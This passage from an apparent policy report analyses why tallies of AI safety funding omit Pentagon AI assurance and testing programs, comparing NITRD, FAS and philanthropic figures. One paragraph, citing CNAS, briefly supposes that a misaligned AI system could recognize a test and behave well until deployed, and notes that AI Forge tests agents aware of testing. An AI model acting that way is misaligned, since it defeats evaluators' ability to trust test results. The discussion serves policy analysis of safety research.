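Definitions were another obstacle. GAO surveyed 39 defense organizations and found no consistent definition of AI or method for tracking it. The center sorted activities into "core AI", "AI enabled" and "AI enabling", but GAO left the definitions out of its public report because the department considered them sensitive. Software for testing classifiers might count as "AI enabling", but none of the three categories is specific to testing.

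A separate reporting rule makes AI in weapons especially hard to find. The department requires its organizations to report AI projects in their information technology budgets, but GAO notes that they don't have to report technology embedded in weapon systems, because it is not readily identifiable in the budget. The classifier on a drone, for example, might not appear in those reports.

The center planned a second phase to add the missing activities and funding information. It was building a searchable database for this, but GAO found that the schedule did not cover all the necessary work or extend beyond December 2021. GAO recommended a more complete plan, and the department agreed.

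GAO's web page tracking the audit's recommendations, *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), now lists that one as "Closed – Implemented". After an October 2023 executive order on AI, the department had given the White House budget office a roadmap with tasks, durations and completion dates. The closure means the department has a plan for the inventory, but it is not evidence that the inventory is complete or includes a reliable total.

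The department also acted on GAO's recommendation for common AI terminology, with a memo in September 2023. One of the seven recommendations is still open, which is to define which organizations are responsible for what when they work together on AI. CDAO issued a charter in November 2024 but had not published the more detailed directive by August 2025, when the department ordered changes to the charter.

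GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) found that the under secretary for research and engineering had not told the military departments how much to invest in each critical technology area and had limited influence over their budgets. Without a planned amount for AI research, or a planned share of it for testing, even a complete inventory would show how much the Defense Department spent but not whether that was more or less than it intended.

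## Why civilian tallies of AI safety spending leave this work out

Most published tallies of AI safety funding leave out defense programs. The main federal count of AI research includes the Pentagon but has no category for safety. Readers can therefore find a figure for AI safety or for defense AI, but not for AI assurance in defense.

### What four tallies count

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online list, estimates what each major funder gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. It is for people who want to get grants, donate or work in grantmaking. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), with about $400 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026. The estimates add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Both totals are somewhat too high because some funders give money to others on the list.

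*Trust Issues*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy group, covers a civilian agency, the National Science Foundation (NSF). It estimates how much of the AI money from NSF's computing directorate went to "trustworthy AI" in FY2018 to FY2022, a figure NSF had not published. The researchers searched NSF's award database for AI terms, which returned about 1,000 grants a year, then read the titles and abstracts of 100 drawn at random from each year. Research on interpretability, robustness, fairness and privacy received about 10 to 15 percent of the AI money each year, with robustness receiving the most, at about 6 percent. The smaller shares are uncertain because many of the sampled grants had nothing to do with AI, so a share of 2 percent might depend on one or two awards.

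*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index comparing countries, has a yes-or-no criterion for whether a government has set up dedicated funding for AI safety research, but it does not add up the money.

The fourth tally is NITRD (2026), the White House's annual report on computing research, named for the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program. It sorts federal agencies' research spending into 12 subjects, one of which is AI.

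| Tally | What it counts | Where the data come from | Total | Defense programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI safety funder bulletin* | Each funder's AI safety grants, with no common definition | Funders' websites and announcements, plus estimates | About $550 million for 2025 | None |
| FAS | Interpretability, robustness, fairness and privacy | 500 sampled NSF awards | 10 to 15 percent of the directorate's AI money | None, since it covers only NSF |
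| *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* | Whether dedicated safety funding exists | Safety institutes' websites, funding announcements and paper databases, among others | No amount | Possible, but defense budget books are not among the listed sources |
| NITRD | All AI research, with no safety category | Reports from agencies | $4.2 billion for FY2025 (estimated) | Separate rows for the department and DARPA |

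The missing amounts are large enough to change the safety tallies. TRMC had $99.0 million for its autonomy and AI project in FY2023, more than any funder in the bulletin gave in 2025 except Coefficient Giving. The project's FY2022 funding, $21.0 million, roughly equals the $20 million or so a year that FAS reports for NSF's dedicated programs on trustworthy AI. The TRMC project also paid for computing equipment, so these comparisons overstate its research spending.

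Some counts of federal AI research openly exclude defense. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* compares non-defense spending, which it puts at roughly $3.3 billion, with the target of $16 billion by FY2025 that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence set in 2021. The comparison is fair because both figures exclude defense, but a reader who quotes the $3.3 billion as "federal AI research" would leave out the Pentagon's share.

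### The defense amounts in NITRD's tables

NITRD's AI total combines the AI category with an estimate of the AI share of work in the other 11 categories, such as robotics and cybersecurity. The table adds up the defense amounts from NITRD.

| | FY2024 actual | FY2025 estimated | FY2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of War, AI category | $359.4 million | $429.9 million | $340.3 million |
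| DARPA, AI category | $322.3 million | $323.9 million | $241.8 million |
| Department of War, AI work in other categories | $123.9 million | $100.7 million | $54.0 million |
| Defense total | $805.6 million | $854.5 million | $636.1 million |
| All agencies | $3,911.3 million | $4,191.3 million | $2,822.8 million |
| Defense share | 20.6% | 20.4% | 22.5% |

Subtracting the defense total from the FY2025 figure for all agencies leaves $3.3 billion, which matches CSIS's non-defense figure. The FY2026 column shows the president's request, even though Congress had passed that year's regular defense appropriations before the report came out in May 2026.

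NITRD's AI category includes "security and resilience of AI systems", which covers interpretability, control and defense against adversarial attacks. This describes much of DARPA's assurance work well, but NITRD gives no amount for it. "Assured autonomy" is listed under a different category, for networked physical systems, where DARPA reported no money in any of the three years. Robot testing falls under a third category. Adding up AI assurance spending would require dividing at least three categories with no published basis for the split.

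The defense rows also undercount military AI. CDAO had $811.3 million in its research lines in FY2025, but NITRD reports only $530.6 million for AI across the whole department outside DARPA, so at least a third of CDAO's money must be missing from the AI figures. That may be reasonable, since much of it paid for command-and-control and data platforms. GovWin counts $20.9 billion for AI-related defense programs in the FY2025 request, more than 24 times NITRD's defense total for that year, mostly because of GovWin's full-cost method.

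A chart of federal research spending that crosses FY2023 would also show a jump that was partly a change in reporting. GovWin's *AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement* explains that the total NITRD budget rose by $1.8 billion over the FY2022 request, to $9.6 billion, mainly because the Pentagon started to report its AI research. A NITRD chart of the FY2025 request puts the Office of the Secretary of Defense under "Other", along with the Coast Guard and the Federal Aviation Administration. TRMC belongs to that office, so any of its AI testing money in the chart would be under "Other".

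### Definitions of safety

Civilian tallies may omit this work because people in the field use "AI safety" narrowly. Much of the philanthropic money goes to reducing the risk of a catastrophe from very capable AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, gives most of its grants to reducing existential risk from AI, according to a longer copy of the bulletin. A central worry is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. DARPA's Assured Autonomy program dealt with a different problem. A truck that misjudges its distance from an obstacle in the snow is not pursuing unintended goals, so a list limited to misalignment could reasonably leave the program out.

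But the bulletin also covers work outside misalignment. It includes Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit whose safety work covers the welfare of AI systems, and the OpenAI Foundation, whose work on AI resilience includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Checking whether a drone mistakes a bus for a tank is at least as close to the ordinary meaning of safety as these topics are.

The explanation does not hold at all for FAS. Its robustness category covers work that makes AI systems more reliable when their inputs are unfamiliar or adversarial, such as a project that helps a vision model learn useful patterns instead of misleading ones. DARPA's GARD program easily fits that category, and FAS would almost certainly have counted the program if NSF had funded it.

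NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, which FAS names as an example of trustworthy AI funding, supports research on "learning-enabled systems", the same term DARPA used for Assured Autonomy. NSF announced $10.9 million in awards under the program. GARD's request for FY2024 alone was $10.0 million. The tally counts the NSF program but not GARD, which is similar in size and subject, because different agencies paid for them.

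### Grants and contracts

Another partial explanation is that tallies rely on grant databases, while the Pentagon often pays for research through contracts or "other transactions", a flexible kind of agreement outside most procurement rules. A count of grants would miss HRL Laboratories' work on Assured Autonomy, which was done under a contract, and the only public amounts for SABER, which are also for contracts.

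Grant databases do contain plenty of defense research. *Spurring Science* (Schoeberl and Dohmen, 2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, studied 235,692 competitive federal grants awarded between 2017 and May 2023 and classified 19,459 as AI research. The Navy awarded about 2,300 of those, more than the National Institutes of Health and second only to NSF's 8,800. AI made up roughly a quarter of the grants from each of the three military departments and more than 30 percent of DARPA's. Anyone compiling a tally from the same data would find hundreds of defense AI grants a year.

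Schoeberl and Dohmen did not sort the grants by topic within AI, but suggested this as a subject for further research. They also warned that agencies report their grants in very different ways. The data therefore show that defense grants can be counted, but not how many of them concern robustness or testing.

Spending records for civilian grants are often unclear or incomplete as well. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025) examines 40,514 notices of funding opportunities that federal agencies published on Grants.gov from 2009 to 2024 and identifies AI-related grants that those records missed. The same approach could work for defense, since DARPA published solicitations for both GARD and SABER.

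Contracts can be counted, so leaving them out is a choice. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts US public spending on AI from 2013 to 2024 at about $20.4 billion, including contracts and grants. That figure covers AI in general, so it does not solve the problem of identifying assurance work.

### Buried and classified amounts

Civilian tallies may also miss assurance money because it is often included in the amount for a larger project. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, had a similar problem tracking AI research across the federal government, particularly at the program level. It blames the lack of standardized reporting and the irregular timing of appropriations (SCSP 2024).

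This explains the omission of CDAO's testing tools and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group well, but not that of TRMC's project or Assured Autonomy. Both have published yearly amounts, which a compiler could have copied without estimating anything.

NSF's safety spending had no published amount either, so FAS read a sample of awards. Someone could do the same with a sample of the Pentagon's R-2A exhibits. This would be harder because a single exhibit can describe a dozen efforts, but it would not require secret information.

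Secrecy is the least convincing explanation for why civilian tallies leave out some defense programs. GARD released its tools publicly, and DARPA promoted them. Assured Autonomy and SABER had public solicitations, and TRMC's descriptions of its AI tools are more detailed than many grant abstracts. Any defense total would be too low if it left out classified testing, but that doesn't explain why public programs are missing.

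### Reliability as capability research

Some people would leave out defense assurance because they see it as capability research, which makes AI systems better at their tasks. They reason that making a weapon more reliable makes it a better weapon.

Safety research is hard to separate from capability research in any setting. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a paper on dividing computing power between safety research and other uses, treats this difficulty as a real obstacle to enforcing any such division and notes that legitimate safety research can also advance capability.

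One of TRMC's tools, for example, finds pictures that a vision system identifies inconsistently. Testers can put those pictures in a report to a commander as evidence of the system's limits, which is assurance, or developers can use them to retrain the system and make it more capable. The budget would show the same amount in either case.

The same ambiguity arises in civilian tallies, which mostly count the work anyway. FAS gave each grant a primary research direction and, where it seemed justified, a second or third. Counting every project at least partly focused on trustworthy AI raised that category's share of the money from 10–15 percent to about 18 percent. A robustness grant to a university counted as trustworthy AI even if the resulting model also performed better. A stricter rule for the Pentagon would need a separate justification, such as the purpose of the weapon.

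There is little sign that compilers leave out defense for this reason. FAS chose NSF's computing directorate because it is NSF's main funder of AI research and because covering a single directorate kept the study focused. The researchers suggested that others could extend the method to agencies that publish their awards.

The simplest explanation, which also fits the most cases, is that compilers usually begin with a list of funders that doesn't include defense organizations. The bulletin was meant to help people find grants and jobs in philanthropy, and a program element at TRMC is of little use to them. Definitions, databases and buried amounts don't matter until someone looks at the Pentagon, but they would then become the main obstacles.

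### Whether defense assurance is safety research

One argument for including defense work is that it shares methods with civilian safety research. AI Forge's three subjects (interpretability, control and adversarial robustness) are also central to civilian work. NSF describes the program's aims as AI that is more reliable in high-stakes settings, understandable to its operators and secure in contested environments, and a hospital could want the same things.

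The fields also share people. University of Chicago and Google researchers worked on GARD's tools. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, by DARPA program manager Matthew Marge, offered universities projects lasting up to a year and worth $750,000 to $3 million or more. In June 2026 someone posted it on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work, and described the program as a way to get alignment research into government and military use. If an alignment researcher moved from a foundation grant to an AI Forge project and kept working on the same problem, a tally of philanthropic grants would show safety funding falling.

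Civilian policy groups sometimes treat DARPA as part of the AI safety field. In a proposal on AI assurance and security, FAS suggested that DARPA's Information Innovation Office use its expertise to design secure environments for AI agents to eliminate risks from rogue agents.

One objection to counting this work is that sharing methods with AI safety research doesn't make it safety research. Missile guidance and medical imaging both use neural networks, but nobody would count missile guidance as medical research. This is a good reason to exclude whole budget lines, or anything that merely uses the same techniques. It is a weaker reason to exclude a named effort whose purpose is to produce evidence about how an AI system behaves.

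The strongest argument for leaving this work out is that it studies a different kind of failure from AI safety research. A report on misalignment in national security by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a think tank, describes earlier accidents with Patriot missile systems. In 1991 a software timing error stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran. In 2003 Patriot systems shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied service members. CNAS notes that such accidents have driven decades of investment in testing, but it argues that misalignment poses distinct challenges.

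Testers can find a timing error by recreating the conditions that caused it, but a misaligned system might recognize a test and behave well until it is in real use. Spending on ordinary reliability testing could therefore grow for years without reducing that risk, and a tally that included it might make the world look better prepared than it is.

This is a good reason to separate the two kinds of work, but the separation doesn't match the one between defense and civilian research. AI Forge's challenges include testing agents that may know they are being tested. Much of what FAS counted, including fairness and privacy, has little to do with misalignment. A tally of only misalignment research would leave out those subjects as well as TRMC's project, but would include part of AI Forge.

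The other argument for exclusion is that the goals differ. Civilian safety research usually aims to protect the public, while a military wants a system that carries out its mission, which may be to kill people. Better testing can protect people by preventing a strike on a school bus or on friendly troops. But a commander may also use a weapon more often because it has passed its tests, so total harm could rise even if each strike is more accurate. Budget data can't show which effect is larger.

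The two traditions also judge safety differently. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces modern risk thresholds, the levels of risk that a society will accept, to Cold War analyses of nuclear systems. Evaluators still judge defense and safety-critical systems against such thresholds, but governments have not agreed on any for AI. A test program can show that a classifier makes two errors in a hundred and that its requirement allows two, but the work funded as assurance does not determine whether that error rate is acceptable.

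Whether defense work belongs in a tally depends on what the tally is for. A tally meant to show how much the country spends on making AI robust and testable is wrong if it omits the Pentagon. A tally of work on losing control of very capable AI should leave out most of the programs described so far. The choice would matter if governments adopted spending targets. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* cites a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A third of the $2.2 billion that the Pentagon lists for research on AI itself in FY2027 is about $730 million. Whether the department met that target could depend entirely on whether its testing counted.

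DARPA describes the AI Forge challenges as "underfunded and under-explored". That is plausible, but nobody can check it without a count of what the Pentagon already spends on similar work.

### What a combined tally would have to state

A tally that included defense assurance would need to give readers enough information to take it out again. It should put defense in its own rows and state:

- the definition of safety or assurance, with the same rule for partial matches in civilian and defense work
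- the defense organizations and budget books that the compiler searched
- the fiscal year of each amount, and whether it is a request, an enacted amount or an actual
- whether each amount covers only assurance or a larger project
- which amounts are missing, as distinct from zero
- any money that could appear in more than one row

The status of each amount matters because the figures come from different kinds of records. A foundation may announce a grant that covers several years, while a defense budget exhibit lists each year's funding separately. Foundations also often report by calendar year instead of fiscal year.

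NSF ran Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, so a civilian tally that added NSF's $10.9 million to the foundations' own totals could count some dollars twice. Adding DARPA and NSF spending together could do the same with money for AI Forge.

For FY2024, the defense rows of such a tally might look like this:

| Effort | FY2024 amount | Status | What the amount covers |
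|---|---|---|---|
| TRMC autonomy and AI project | $47.4 million | Request | Whole project, including computing equipment |
| GARD | $10.0 million | Request | Whole program |
| Assured Autonomy | Missing | Unknown | One contract ran until about September 2024 |
| CDAO testing tools | Missing | Unknown | Probably part of a larger project |
| Classified programs | Not public | Unknown | Unknown |

The Pentagon requested $57.4 million for two named efforts, and other efforts are unknown. Saying that it spent $57.4 million on AI safety would be wrong, because the amounts are requests, the list of efforts is incomplete, and some of the money was for equipment.

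Applying a civilian percentage would not reliably fill the gaps, because nothing shows that the Pentagon divides its AI money as NSF's computing directorate does. The Pentagon and DARPA together had $681.7 million in NITRD's AI category in FY2024, and FAS's share of 10 to 15 percent would give $68 million to $102 million. A tally could include that range only as a labeled guess, outside the total.

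NITRD could produce better numbers than any outside compiler. Its report already includes a table for research on advanced wireless networks, a subset of one of its 12 categories. For FY2025, that table lists $134.2 million for the Office of the Secretary of War, $12.4 million for DARPA and $1.2 million for the Navy. NITRD could publish the same kind of table for the security and resilience of AI systems, which it describes as a focus area. Agencies would still have to decide how to divide mixed projects, but they already make such estimates when they report the AI share of their work in other categories.
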